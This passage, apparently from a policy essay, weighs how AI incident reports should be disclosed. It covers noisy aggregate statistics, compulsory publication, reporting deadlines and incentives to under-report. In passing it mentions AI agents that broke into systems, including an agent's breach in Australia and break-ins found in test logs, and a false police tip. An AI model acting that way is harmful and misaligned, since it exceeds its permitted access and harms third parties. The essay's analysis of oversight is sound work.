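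The method has limits that are a problem for AI incidents. If the publisher releases the same total every month with fresh noise, a competitor can average the figures and cancel most of the noise. The calculation above also covers only one report, so a company that files ten has much weaker protection against others learning that it filed any. Nor does noise increase the number of companies that could have filed a report. California's first yearly summary is due in January 2027, and only a few developers are big enough to have to report. If the state has received one report, an anonymised summary will describe one incident at one of those companies, and readers may be able to guess which one from the news.

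Engineers are hurt most when details are removed from incident reports, but a confidential exchange can give them more detail than public totals do, provided it limits who may see each report. Other readers would probably find broad totals and a few well-documented cases published with consent more useful than a large table of noisy numbers.

### Should companies have to publish?

The best argument for compulsory publication is that outsiders can correct a public account. Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR each changed what readers knew about the same attack, and regulators who received only OpenAI's first statement would have had less reason to doubt it. When publication is voluntary, companies can also leave out whatever they would rather not discuss. Google reportedly saw no need to announce its incident, but people who depend on a system may disagree with its supplier about what they need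 to know.

Delay is another reason for a legal duty to report. According to the TechRadar piece, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm its own. A deadline would help when the company already knew about the incident. Deadlines normally run from discovery, so one would not have helped with the false police tip, which Anthropic had not noticed.

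The strongest objection to compulsory publication is that a company forced to publish everything it finds has a reason to look less carefully. Anthropic discovered its break-ins only by searching its old test runs. If publication had been required and punishment likely, leaving the logs alone would have been less risky for the company. Pustozerova and colleagues warn, citing the Biological Weapons Convention, that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. The comparison is loose because the convention applies to countries, not companies, but the incentive is similar.

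Lawmakers could reduce this problem by treating companies more leniently when they find and report their own failures promptly, as the FAA does. They could also require companies to keep and search logs, so that they could not plead ignorance. A waiver should not cover victims' claims, since the victims never agreed to it.

Publication can also help attackers if it comes before the flaw is fixed. Aim Security waited until Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, and a legal deadline of 30 days for publication would have left Copilot's customers exposed for months. SAFE's draft allows for security, legal and investigative constraints on the 30-day report, which is sensible but lets the company decide whether those constraints apply. A regulator that already holds the confidential report could decide instead, and could set a new date each time it grants a delay.

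The Eurasia Review article proposes confidential technical reports alongside public summaries that give the scope of the event, its consequences, the limits of the investigation and the steps taken to prevent another. Compulsory summaries seem justified for serious incidents and for any in which an agent entered a third party's system, even if it did no damage. For ordinary near misses, the case for naming the company is weak. Other engineers can learn from the mechanism without the name, and a company that expects news coverage each time a safeguard works will probably stop reporting near misses.

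OpenAI can afford independent investigators and protected logs much more easily than a start-up that rents its agent from another company. The Eurasia Review article suggests common templates and shared testing facilities to spread the cost. The duty to report could also depend on who holds the evidence, so that a small company reports what it lost and its suppliers add information from their own records.
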